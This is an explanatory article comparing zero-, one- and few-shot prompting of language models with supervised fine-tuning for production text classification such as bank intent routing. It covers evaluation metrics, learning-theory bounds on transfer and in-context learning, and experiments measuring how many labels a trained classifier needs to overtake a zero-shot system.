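# Few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot learning compared with supervised learning in production

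## What the methods are and what would count as a match

Supervised learning is the usual way to build software that sorts things into categories. People collect examples of the inputs the software will receive and label each one with the right answer. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs mostly agree with the labels. Few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot learning aim for the same result with a handful of labelled examples, one, or none. They can work because the model has already been trained at length on general material, most of it unrelated to the task. Whether this general training can replace labelling for a company that has no labels depends partly on what the company would accept as a replacement.

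For example, a bank may need to send each written message from a customer to the right team. It gives each message one intent from a fixed list of things a customer may want, such as activating a card or reporting a theft. Researchers often study this task because good public test sets exist for it. Banking77 contains banking questions under 77 intents. CLINC150 contains requests to a digital assistant under 150 intents, and one version adds messages that fit none of them.

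### Building the router four ways

For supervised learning, staff first label each of several thousand past messages with its intent. The simplest model worth training on these labels is a logistic regression over word counts. For each intent, the training program finds a weight for every word and word pair, and the model picks the intent with the highest weighted total. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) reports that such a model takes under a tenth of a millisecond per message. But the model starts with no knowledge of English, so it treats "pinched" and "stolen" as unrelated strings unless the labelled messages happen to link them.

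Pretraining removes that handicap. A language model learns to predict hidden or upcoming words across an enormous body of text, which needs no labelling because the correct words are already in it. To turn the pretrained model into a router, the bank adds a new output layer with one output per intent and continues training on its own labelled messages. This is called fine-tuning, and it is still supervised learning. For sorting text, engineers usually start from fairly small models such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, puts the typical requirement for fine-tuning at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task.

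The zero-shot method doesn't use the bank's labelled messages. A large language model receives a written instruction, called a prompt, and its weights stay unchanged. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reproduces a prompt for Banking77. The prompt describes the model's job as classifying intents for a banking assistant, lists the 77 intent names, instructs the model to return only one name, and ends with the customer's message. The model's continuation of this text is its answer.

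A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, such as a past message labeled with its intent, and a few-shot prompt adds several. In-context learning means adapting to a task from examples in the input, without changing the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy at 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit. Examples do not always improve accuracy. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) sorted 231 real emails into six types using Google's Gemma 4 26B. Accuracy was 0.74 without examples and 0.73 with three examples of each type in the prompt. Each email also cost six to eight times as much with the examples, because every request included them.

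Authors count "shots" in two ways, which can mislead readers. In the GPT-3 paper, one-shot means one example in the whole prompt. Elsewhere the number is per class, so Lucca's three shots came to eighteen examples. For the bank's 77 intents, a five-shot prompt contains five examples by the first count, which leaves at least 72 intents with none, and 385 by the second.

Counting examples per class is the older usage and comes from image recognition, where one-shot learning meant learning a new kind of object from a single picture. In the 2000s Fei-Fei Li, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona built a system that could model motorbikes from six photographs after it had modelled spotted cats, faces and aeroplanes. It had learned from the earlier categories what a coherent object generally looks like, so it needed the six photographs only for the details specific to motorbikes. Zero-shot learning followed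 in 2008 and 2009 and used descriptions of the new class instead of pictures. For example, a program trained on horses can pick out a zebra if it is also told that zebras look like striped horses.

Brown and colleagues moved the examples from training into GPT-3's input. They kept the name "few-shot learning" because both the old and new kinds draw on a broad range of earlier tasks. They noted that "zero-shot" had become ambiguous, since some researchers used it for any method that leaves the weights unchanged, even when the prompt contains examples. Their own terms refer to the number of examples in the prompt, as do those in most later work on language models. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining.

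### Typed decision models

A prompted language model answers in text, which the bank's software has to convert back into an intent. Sometimes the answer is sensible but not on the list of intents. Rodrigues and Vas found this on ATIS, a test set of airline queries, where Anthropic's Claude Haiku often returned plausible combinations of intents in a form the official list did not use.

A typed decision model avoids the problem by writing no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines it as a model that takes some text, a question and a closed list of options, and returns a probability for each option. A trained classifier can also return probabilities, but its list of classes is fixed in training, whereas the bank can add an intent to a typed decision model by adding a line to the request. TypeSafe released the first such product, Jev, in September 2026. *Introducing System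 One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by the company's founder, gives a price of $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. By November, OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and others offered competing models, which Bodner (2026) tested in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*.

TypeSafe has not published how Jev works inside, but open versions show one way to do it. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a language model reads the request once, and a final layer produces one score per option. That layer starts as a copy of the part of the model that scores the letters A, B and C as possible next words, and supervised training on decision tasks then improves its scores. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that this is close to what researchers already did with ordinary language models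 when they compared the probabilities of a fixed set of label names. Tang and Zheng reviewed the first 28 papers on the subject and found no accuracy advantage from the typed output itself; Jev's clearest gains were in speed and price.

A typed decision model is best thought of as another way to run a zero-shot method, though it can also use examples. When Bodner added one fixed labelled example to the description of each option, Jev's accuracy rose by 4.6 points on CLINC150 and fell by 1.3 points on LEDGAR, a set of legal clauses.

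### Accuracy and macro-F1

Suppose the bank has only three intents, and a test set of 100 messages holds 80 balance questions, 15 transfers and 5 reports of a stolen card. Router A gets 93 right and router B gets 90, so A has the higher accuracy (the share of right answers).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each intent, so five stolen-card messages count as much as eighty balance questions. An intent's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, which simplifies to 2 × correct ÷ (predicted + actual). Precision is the share of messages the router labelled with that intent that truly had it. Recall is the share of messages with that intent that the router labelled correctly.

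| Intent | Actual | A predicted | A correct | A's F1 | B predicted | B correct | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 80 | 84 | 79 | 0.963 | 76 | 73 | 0.936 |
| Transfer | 15 | 16 | 14 | 0.903 | 18 | 13 | 0.788 |
| Stolen card | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 6 | 4 | 0.727 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 93 | **0.622** | 100 | 90 | **0.817** |

Router A never picks "stolen card", which barely lowers its accuracy but cuts its macro-F1 by a third. A program that labelled every message a balance question would reach 80% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.30.

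Accuracy can also be much higher than macro-F1 on real data. In Lucca's inbox, always guessing the most common type gives 57% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.12. A logistic regression trained on about 200 labelled emails had the highest accuracy of any system there (0.79, against 0.74 for Gemma), but its macro-F1 was lower than Gemma's (0.47 against 0.54) because it never predicted the two rarest types. On ATIS, where 71% of the test queries are about flights, Rodrigues and Vas found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 95.9% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 63.1 out of 100. The word-count model had slightly lower accuracy, 95.2%, but a higher macro-F1, 68.0.

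Macro-F1 also has weaknesses. Lucca's two rarest types had five and three emails, so a single email could move the average noticeably. Opitz and Burst (2019) showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that researchers use the same name for two formulas, whose results can differ by as much as 0.5. The other formula averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them.

### Four meanings of "match"

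A claim that a zero-shot or few-shot method matches supervised learning may be about accuracy against a supervised model trained on the same few labels, accuracy against one trained on all the labels, reliability, or total cost.

Equal accuracy with the same few labels is usually the easiest match to reach, because a supervised model can learn little from so few examples. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa on 100 labelled messages from CLINC150. It scored 76.3 macro-F1 points below Jev, which had no labels. A large gap is expected because 100 labels leave at least 50 of the 150 intents without an example. The result also depends on which model is trained. On sentences from financial news, a larger pretrained model fine-tuned on 100 labels beat Jev by 8.5 points. The number of labels a trained model needs to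 clearly outperform, called its crossover budget, varies widely between tasks.

Jev and Claude Haiku each roughly matched a model trained on all the labels on CLINC150 but lost to one on a second test set. On CLINC150, DeBERTa scored 0.980 after training on nearly 15,000 messages and Jev scored 0.978. That is a match for practical purposes, though the test gave each system only 18 or 19 options per message, always including the right one. On HWU64, a set of home-assistant requests with 64 intents, Jev scored 0.908, three points below a DeBERTa trained on the full set (0.939) but 62 points above one trained on 100 labels. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku the complete list of intents, and it scored 88.5% on CLINC150 against RoBERTa's 89.1%, a statistical tie, but lost by 11.8 points on ATIS.

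RoBERTa and Claude tied overall on CLINC150, but they made different mistakes. RoBERTa got 96.0% of the ordinary requests right and Claude 89.2%. Of the messages that fitted no intent, Claude caught 85.6% and RoBERTa 58.1%. A bank that can easily undo a misrouted message might prefer RoBERTa, and a bank whose software acts on every message without a check should probably prefer Claude. Reliability also covers whether a model's stated confidence is accurate enough to decide which messages go to a person. In Lucca's inbox, the trained logistic regression had the highest accuracy, but the actions that followed from its answers ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, against 3 for Gemma.

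Total cost covers labelling, computing, mistakes and maintenance. On CLINC150, Claude tied with RoBERTa but took a median of 981 milliseconds and cost $0.25 per thousand messages, against 2.4 milliseconds and no charge per message for RoBERTa. Claude has the advantage when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two imaginary apps of 75 each and trained RoBERTa on one. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the other, because it had no outputs for the new intents. Claude scored about 94% on both with no training, so a company that launches a new app every month would save a round of labelling each time.

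Mistakes can also be given different penalties. Lucca assigned 1 for a useless task, 0.5 for a needless draft reply, 1 for a junk email left in the inbox and a variable amount *c* for an important email ignored. The logistic regression, as first trained, had a lower total penalty than Gemma when *c* was below 6.7 and a higher one when *c* was above it. At *c* = 10, the totals were 129.5 for the logistic regression and 99.5 for Gemma, though with so few emails the gap could easily be due to chance.

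### What production adds to a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled messages, usually from the same source as the training data. The bank receives a stream of messages, and the ones it most needs to catch may be the rarest. Bodner tested a cascade for spotting toxic prompts, in which a cheap model handles the high-confidence cases and passes the rest on. It came within 1.5 points on accuracy but lost 7.3 points of precision on the toxic class.

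The stream also changes. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank where a service outage raises complaints from one message in ten to four in ten, although the complaints read the same as before. New categories appear too, and in one of Lucca's tests, 13 of the 352 emails belonged to projects that did not exist when Lucca wrote the list of options.

A bank usually decides how many errors it can accept, then asks how many messages the router can handle alone. In the outage example, a message goes to a person if the model is less than 90% confident. The bank can't work out from a benchmark average how many messages that rule will send to people, or how many wrong answers will get through at 95% confidence. A method can also be too slow to use, however accurate it is. Rodrigues and Vas, who work on a voice-assistant platform, use 500 milliseconds as the limit for conversation. Claude's median response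 time was nearly twice that, and one call in twenty took longer than about 1.8 seconds.

Both approaches need upkeep. A trained classifier needs fresh labels and retraining when the intents change, and a hosted model can change without any action by the customer. When Bodner put wrongly labelled examples into the requests, version 1.14 of Jev lost 3.7 points more than version 1.13 had on the same items, so a prompt that worked one month needs retesting the next. Retesting takes labels, even for a method that needed none to start. The email assistant in Lucca's study stored a type for every message, assigned by keyword rules and an earlier language model, and nobody had checked these types. On the labelled sample they were right 28% of the time, half the accuracy of always guessing the most common type. Lucca had chosen the sample partly by stored type, so 28% is not an exact production rate,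 and even with 231 labelled emails, each system's accuracy had a margin of five or six points either side.

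## What theory says a few examples can teach

With a vocabulary of 5,000 words and 77 intents, the bank's word-count model has 385,000 weights, all of which it must learn from the labelled messages. A pretrained model has far less to learn from labels, and learning theory can be used to calculate how much less, at least for problems simple enough to solve on paper.

The easiest case is predicting a number. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of *d* measurements plus random noise with variance σ², and least squares (the method that picks the weights with the smallest squared errors) estimates the weights from *n* labelled examples. Its squared error on new cases is then about σ²*d*/*n* higher than that of the best possible weights. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that no method can guarantee an excess below σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* + 1), and that the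 excess for least squares is σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) when the measurements follow a normal distribution. With many more labels than measurements, the σ²*d*/*n* estimate holds even if the truth is not a weighted sum, but the excess is then measured against the best weighted sum.

If the noise variance is 1 and the target excess error is 0.1, the rule gives 10,000 labels for 1,000 measurements and 100 labels for 10. The exact formula for normally distributed measurements gives 11,001 and 111, which is still about a hundredfold reduction. Pretraining can achieve this reduction if only 10 combinations of the 1,000 measurements matter and earlier tasks have revealed which 10.

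### The cost of learning a shared representation

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analysed a learner that works in two stages. It starts with several earlier tasks and fits one shared representation, a function that turns any input into a short list of numbers, along with a separate final rule for each task. When a new task arrives, the learner keeps the representation as it is and fits only a new final rule. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they proved that the excess error on the new task is, with high probability, at most

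(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + *t* × C(F)) / (*n* × *t*)] + √[C(F) / *m*]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t* | number of earlier tasks |
| *n* | labelled examples in each earlier task |
| *m* | labelled examples of the new task |
| H | the set of representations the learner can choose from |
| F | the set of final rules it can choose from |
| C(·) | the complexity of a set, roughly how many adjustable numbers the data must settle |
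| ν | task diversity, meaning how well the earlier tasks cover everything in the representation that a new task might use |

Everything before the plus sign is error in the representation. All *n* × *t* earlier examples help to reduce it, so with enough of them it becomes negligible. The remaining term, √[C(F)/*m*], does not contain C(H) because the new labels are needed only to learn the final rule. Without the earlier tasks, the bound is roughly √[(C(H) + C(F))/*m*]. For logistic regression on *d* inputs that matter only through *r* combinations, the comparison is √(*r*/*m*) with the earlier tasks against √(*d*/*m*) without them, so the labels needed for a given guarantee again fall by a factor of *d*/*r*. These are upper limits on the error, so the actual saving on a given task may be larger or smaller.

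For squared error, Du, Hu and colleagues (2021) obtained a sharper version in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*. In the same notation, the excess error is about σ² × [*dr*/(*nt*) + *r*/*m*], compared with σ²*d*/*m* when training from scratch. In the example above, reducing the representation error to 0.01 would take about a million labelled examples from the earlier tasks, though the bank does not have to pay for those.

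This guarantee depends on the diversity factor ν. Suppose the representation has ten combinations, but every earlier task used only the same three. Labels from those tasks cannot distinguish the right representation from one that is wrong about the other seven, so ν is zero and there is no guarantee for a new task that depends on any of the seven.

### A distinction the representation lacks

If a pretrained model represents a message about a lost card and one about a stolen card with the same list of numbers, any final rule built on that representation must send both to the same team. This is true whether the rule learned from ten labels or ten million.

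Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, worked out the size of this error in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network learns an earlier task perfectly, and in doing so its representation shrinks to the single direction which that task needed. The new task needs a direction at an angle θ to the old one. If only the last layer learns from the *n* new labels, the expected error is

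sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ) / (*n* − 2)

The fraction shrinks as the number of labels *n* grows, but sin²θ does not depend on *n*. When θ is 0°, the two tasks coincide and only noise is left to average out. When θ is 90°, the representation contains nothing useful, and the network does no better than always predicting zero.

Their formulas also cover fine-tuning, where every weight can change, and training from scratch. Here they are for an angle of 30°, a noise variance of 0.04 and 500 input dimensions, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1:

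| New labels | Last layer only | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.263 | 0.981 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.224 | 0.810 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 5,000 | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With 100 labels, the frozen representation has a much lower error than training from scratch. Above about 580 labels, its error is higher and stays higher. Around 500 labels, which is also the number of dimensions, the errors of the other two methods rise sharply because the network fits the noise. Penalising large weights removes this spike when training from scratch. The same penalty does not remove the frozen representation's disadvantage, and with many labels it increases the error.

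Fine-tuning avoids the floor because it can change the representation. In this model, when there are fewer labels than dimensions, fine-tuning beats training from scratch if the angle is below 60° and does worse if it is above 60°. Once labels outnumber dimensions, the pretrained starting point makes no difference.

Because a linear network is very different from a language model, Tahir and colleagues repeated the frozen-representation test with a small nonlinear network, removing from the earlier task some of the features the new task needed. Training from scratch overtook the frozen representation at roughly the number of labels they had predicted, and the prediction became more accurate as the data grew. They also proved that standard measures of distance between two datasets do not necessarily track how well transfer works. Two collections of messages can be close on such a measure even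 when the representation learned from the first lacks features the second needs.

### What examples in a prompt can settle

A prompted model does not refit even its last layer. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, describe its pretraining as practice on many prompts. For each prompt, a random process picks a type of task from a finite list, such as straight-line or curved relations between two quantities, then picks one task of that type and generates examples of it. The model sees *k* examples and predicts the answer for a new input.

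The best possible player of this game is the Bayes predictor. It considers every task that could have produced the examples, weights each by how probable it is in light of them, and averages the tasks' answers. For squared error, any model's expected error then splits exactly into two parts:

in-context error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of the Bayes predictor. The posterior variance measures how much the answer for the new input varies across the tasks that are still plausible after *k* examples, and even a perfect predictor cannot remove it. Better pretraining can lower the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which falls only when the prompt contains more examples. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, Wakayama and Suzuki proved that the Bayes gap shrinks as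 the pretraining prompts become longer and more numerous, provided the network grows too.

Examples reveal the type of task much faster than they reveal its details. Each example multiplies the odds between one type and another. If an average example is four times as probable under the true type as under a rival, three examples turn even odds into 64 to 1, and five turn them into 1,024 to 1. Estimates of the details improve only as noise averages out. By the least-squares rule, ten unknown weights leave an error of 10σ²/*n* after *n* examples, so cutting that error tenfold takes ten times as many examples. Similarly, in Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem, the posterior variance is at most the error of the best learner that already knows the type, plus an amount that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

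In one experiment, a network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear problems. After about three examples, its error was close to that of an ideal predictor given the problem type in advance. In a harder version with three types, more noise slowed identification of the type.

For the bank, a few solved messages can make clear that the job is to sort by what the customer wants, and what form the answer should take. They cannot show where this bank draws the line between a delayed transfer and a failed one, or where it draws the line for most of its other intents. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. In this setting it does both, and recognition is nearly finished before much learning has happened. This may also be why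 three examples per type did nothing for Gemma on Lucca's emails, since the written instruction had perhaps already identified the task. That is a guess, because the theorem does not cover instructions.

A change in the inputs affects the Bayes gap and the posterior variance differently. If the messages change after pretraining but the tasks and the noise stay the same, the Bayes gap can change by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompts. This distance is the least average movement that turns one distribution into the other. The constant is larger when predictions react sharply to small changes in the input. The posterior variance depends only on the new prompts, so a mismatch with pretraining adds nothing to it. A bank that adds examples to its prompt because the messages have become unfamiliar is therefore reducing the posterior variance, but the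 harm from the mismatch is in the Bayes gap. If the bank changes its definition of a complaint, the task itself has changed and the result no longer applies.

### Why high accuracy takes extra examples

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, asked how many more examples a transformer needs than an ideal learner to reach the same error. Their tasks were noisy curves made of sine and cosine waves, with 3 to 21 unknown weights. The ideal learner was Bayesian model averaging, the Bayes predictor for these curves. The researchers trained a GPT-2-style network for each of nine combinations of noise and signal strength, on prompts of up to 50 examples, and tested it on prompts of up to 100.

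The targets were errors that the transformer itself reached, ordered from easy to hard. For the easiest 30%, the hardest of which took about 19 examples, the transformer needed at most 1.1 times as many examples as the ideal learner. The ratio was about 1.2 at the 70% mark and about 1.45 at the hardest target, which the paper describes as often needing 1.5 times the examples. The transformer kept improving as examples were added, but it learned less from each one than the ideal learner did.

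The ideal learner is a demanding standard, so Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformer with ordinary statistical methods that choose a single curve family and fit it. With few examples, the transformer beat all of them. For the hardest fifth of the targets, these methods did better, and in about 20% of cases the transformer missed the target even with three times as many examples as the best method.

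Their explanation is that the Bayes gap stops shrinking while the ideal learner's own error continues to fall. As a made-up example, suppose the ideal learner's error after *k* examples is 1/*k*, and the transformer's error is always 0.005 higher. To reach an error of 0.1, the ideal learner needs 10 examples and the transformer 11. For 0.02 they need 50 and 67, and for 0.01 they need 100 and 200. The transformer never reaches 0.005. Each new example reduces the error by less than the one before, so the transformer needs more and more extra examples to make up for the fixed gap as the target error gets lower. Joo and Klabjan proved that their lower bound on the extra examples stays constant only if the gap is smaller than the improvement from a single further example, or if examples hardly lose value as they accumulate. Neither condition is likely to hold in a long prompt.

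Joo and Klabjan call this inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, which is stronger than what they proved. Their proof assumes that beyond some prompt length the gap never drops below a fixed positive amount, an assumption they took from their own curves, which flattened out. They also trained with prompts of 100 and 200 examples and with networks up to three times as large, and the gap became smaller but still did not close as examples were added. This is decent evidence about GPT-2-style networks on one family of curves. Under Wakayama and Suzuki's bound for a simplified transformer, however, more pretraining and a larger network can make the gap as small as one likes. Joo and Klabjan answer that, going by the usual scaling laws, each further reduction would take exponentially more data or computing. Both can be right, and then the practical question is whether a commercial model's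 gap is small enough not to matter at the accuracy a company needs. Answering it takes experiments with real language models and long prompts.

### What does not carry over to commercial models

The transfer bounds assume that the true representation is one the learner can choose, and that labelled earlier tasks cover what the new one needs. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same source. Du and colleagues relax this for linear representations, but the earlier inputs must still vary in every direction the new ones do. Language models learn mostly by predicting words in text of every kind, and their sellers generally keep the training data private, so outsiders cannot calculate ν for Claude or Jev. Some pretrained models for tables come closer to the theory, because their makers generate the training tasks by a known recipe.

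In-context theory has a similar difficulty, since Wakayama and Suzuki assume a finite list of task types and a new task drawn from the same mixture as the practice ones. How close a real model gets to the Bayes predictor also depends on its training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on three kinds of artificial problem and varied the number of different tasks in each one's training. With few tasks, a transformer treated any new task as one of those it had trained on. With many, it made predictions suited to the wider range the tasks came from. With an intermediate number, it generalized this way at first, but after longer training it relied on the tasks it had trained on. Two models with the same design could therefore respond quite differently to the same five examples.

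There is also direct evidence that language models need not follow Bayes' rule. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data in which the order of the examples carried no information. If a Bayesian predictor invents further examples of such data and adds them to the real ones, its forecast should not change on average, because it has learned nothing new. The models' forecasts held steady over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones in some settings. All four models are now old and current ones may do better, but GPT-4 was already a capable few-shot model when it failed.

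Finally, most of these results concern predicting numbers, and in all of them the learner's only information about a new task comes from labelled examples. A language model can get a good deal of information from the intent names in a Banking77 prompt before it sees any example. Jev nearly tied with a fully trained classifier on CLINC150 without any labels, and none of the formulas above accounts for the option names that made this possible. The formulas also do not give a crossover budget for the bank, because the constants are unknown, and so is the angle between what a commercial model has learned and what the bank needs. To estimate that angle, the bank would have to label some messages, train on them and see where the error stops falling.

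## Experiments that count the labels a trained model needs to overtake

Researchers estimate how many labels a trained model needs to beat a zero-shot system by using public data sets that already have thousands of labels. They hide most of the labels, train on a few, and reveal more until the trained model does better.

### How to measure a crossover budget

Iqbal and colleagues did this on five English data sets, with Jev as the zero-shot system, in six steps:

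1. Run Jev on the test set and save its answers.
2. Draw 100 examples from the training set, keeping the class proportions, and train a rival such as DeBERTa on them.
3. Repeat with four more random draws, which gives five trained models.
4. Do the same with 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 labels, with 5,000 where the set is large enough, and with the whole training set.
5. At each budget, average the five models' macro-F1 and subtract Jev's score on the same test examples.
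6. Resample the trained models and the test examples 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for the difference.

The crossover budget is the smallest number of labels at which the interval for the trained model's lead lies entirely above zero. On HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, DeBERTa was 2.3 points ahead of Jev with 100 labels, but the interval ran from −1.0 to +5.8. With 250 labels it was 8.9 points ahead, with an interval from 6.3 to 11.4. The crossover therefore lies between 100 and 250 labels.

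The measured crossover also depends on the size of the test set. On TREC-6, a dataset of questions labeled by the type of answer they ask for, DeBERTa matched Jev at roughly 765 labels. At 1,000 labels it led by 3.2 points, but the test set has only 500 questions and the interval around that lead still included zero, so the reported crossover was 1,000 to 2,500 labels. A larger test set could have given a lower crossover with the same models.

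Repeated draws of training examples matter because the performance of a model trained on 100 examples depends a good deal on which 100 it gets. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) revisits an infant audio experiment that seemed to show a crossover when run with a single training seed. With three seeds and an average over many draws, the lead at 50 shots was no longer distinguishable from chance. The choice of examples affected the scores far more than the randomness of training did.

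### The first counts, in 2021 and 2024

The method comes from *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021), which addressed a slightly different question. Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million weights, in two ways on the same labels. One version got a new output layer, like the bank's router. The other kept the model's original ability to fill in a missing word. It read the input with a written question attached and learned to fill the blank with "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on budgets from 10 examples upwards, four times at each budget, for a total of 1,892 training runs. They measured how many more labels the first version needed to match the second's accuracy.

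The written question helped as much as about 3,500 extra labels on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), 750 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 280 on RTE, a smaller set of the MNLI kind. On WiC, it hurt as much as losing 424 labels. A control experiment replaced "yes" and "no" with random first names. This made almost no difference on MNLI, because the model had enough examples to learn what the names stood for. On CB, which has only 250 examples, it removed most of the benefit.

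In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) compared fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base classifiers with prompted Flan-T5 base, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B models. They repeated each fine-tuning run 100 times and everything else 20 times.

They reported two break-even points. At the first, the classifier's average score passes the prompted model's average. The second is stricter: the classifier's average minus one standard deviation has to pass the prompted model's average plus one. Across all models and tasks, the first point came at about 100 labels on average, and the second took 100 to 200% more. The results for the best model of each kind are more informative:

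| Data set | Task | Classes | Labels to pass zero-shot: average / strict | Labels to pass few-shot: average / strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | sentiment | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 |
| MRPC | same meaning or not | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 |
| CoLA | grammatical or not | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / never |
| BoolQ | questions on a passage | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / never |
| AG News | news topic | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 |
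| TREC | question type | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 |
| SNIPS | intent | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / never |
| DBpedia | topic | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 |

The four data sets with several classes need 30 or 40 labels to pass the best zero-shot model, and the four binary ones need 350 or more, so "100 labels" is a poor guide to any particular task. Pecher and colleagues also found that prompted models did much better on data sets that had been part of their pretraining. A company's own messages are not on the public internet, so a trained model may overtake a prompted one on them with fewer labels than a public benchmark suggests.

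### Overtaking Jev in 2026

Iqbal and colleagues used three kinds of trained model. The first is DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger relative of BERT. The second is a word-count model, the logistic regression that the bank might train first. The third is Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights, tuned with QLoRA. This method compresses the model, keeps its original weights fixed, and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. The adapter runs used three seeds and only three label budgets (100, 500 and 2,500), so their ranges are wider.

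| Data set | Classes | Jev's macro-F1 | DeBERTa overtakes at | Word-count model overtakes at | Tuned Qwen overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 0.514 | 100–250 | 500–1,000 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB (financial news) | 3 | 0.752 | 250–500 | never | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 (question type) | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000–2,500 | never | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (intents) | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500–5,000 | never | 500–2,500 |
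| CLINC150 (intents) | 150 | 0.978 | never clearly | never | 500–2,500, barely |

"Never" means that the trained model did not overtake even with the full training set. On CLINC150, that set had about 100 messages per intent, and DeBERTa finished 0.4 points ahead, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.8, which includes zero.

In these results the tasks with few classes need the fewest labels, the reverse of what Pecher and colleagues found. I don't think the number of classes explains either pattern. The crossover depends on how good the zero-shot system already is, and Jev is weak on hate speech and close to perfect on CLINC150. Having more classes also leaves fewer labels for each one. With 2,500 labels, the three-class sets get 833 per class and CLINC150 gets about 17 per intent. Iqbal and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these two causes.

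Both studies include TREC. In 2024, a small fine-tuned model with 30 labels beat the best zero-shot model on TREC, on average. In 2026, a larger classifier needed about 765 labels to match Jev. The set-ups differ in other ways, but improvement in zero-shot systems is the most likely reason for most of the gap. A company choosing today would therefore probably need more labels to overtake a zero-shot model than any comparison with a 2024 model suggests.

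The tuned Qwen did much better than DeBERTa with few labels. With 100 labels, it was 2.6 points behind Jev on CLINC150 and 2.9 behind on HWU64, while DeBERTa was more than 60 points behind on both. Qwen can use the names and descriptions of the intents, so it doesn't have to learn each one from examples. Without tuning, it scores 0.939 on CLINC150. With 500 labels, the tuned Qwen was ahead of Jev on four of the five sets, clearly on two of them, and 0.8 points behind on CLINC150.

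With 2,500 labels on CLINC150, the tuned Qwen led Jev by 0.4 points, with an interval starting at 0.03. But Iqbal and colleagues had chosen each model's settings on a separate labelled set that the budget didn't count. When they reran everything with 20% of each budget held back for choosing settings, the tuned Qwen was 0.2 points behind Jev on CLINC150, which is a tie given the interval of −0.7 to +0.3.

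The rerun also fixed a training problem. In the main experiment, DeBERTa scored lower on CLINC150 with 1,000 labels than with 500, probably because the fixed schedule made fewer passes over the data above 500 labels and ended training too soon. With a different schedule and early stopping, its macro-F1 at 1,000 labels rose from 51.5 to 77.4. None of the crossover ranges for DeBERTa or the word-count model changed, which is good evidence that those ranges don't depend on training details.

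### The short option list

On the two intent sets, each message came with only 18 to 22 options, always including the right one.

The options in such a list can give away the right answer. Iqbal and colleagues first considered offering the right intent along with its closest neighbours. A classifier that saw only the options, not the message, could then pick the right intent for 97.6% of CLINC150 messages, when chance was 5%. They switched to fixed groups, eight for CLINC150 and three for HWU64, so that every message in a group gets the same options.

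A live system needs a way to choose the group of intents for each message. When Iqbal and colleagues used a word-count classifier for this, it chose the wrong group for 6.2% of CLINC150 messages and 7.0% of HWU64 messages. A wrong group leaves the correct intent off the model's list, so every system lost five to six points of accuracy, though their ranking stayed the same.

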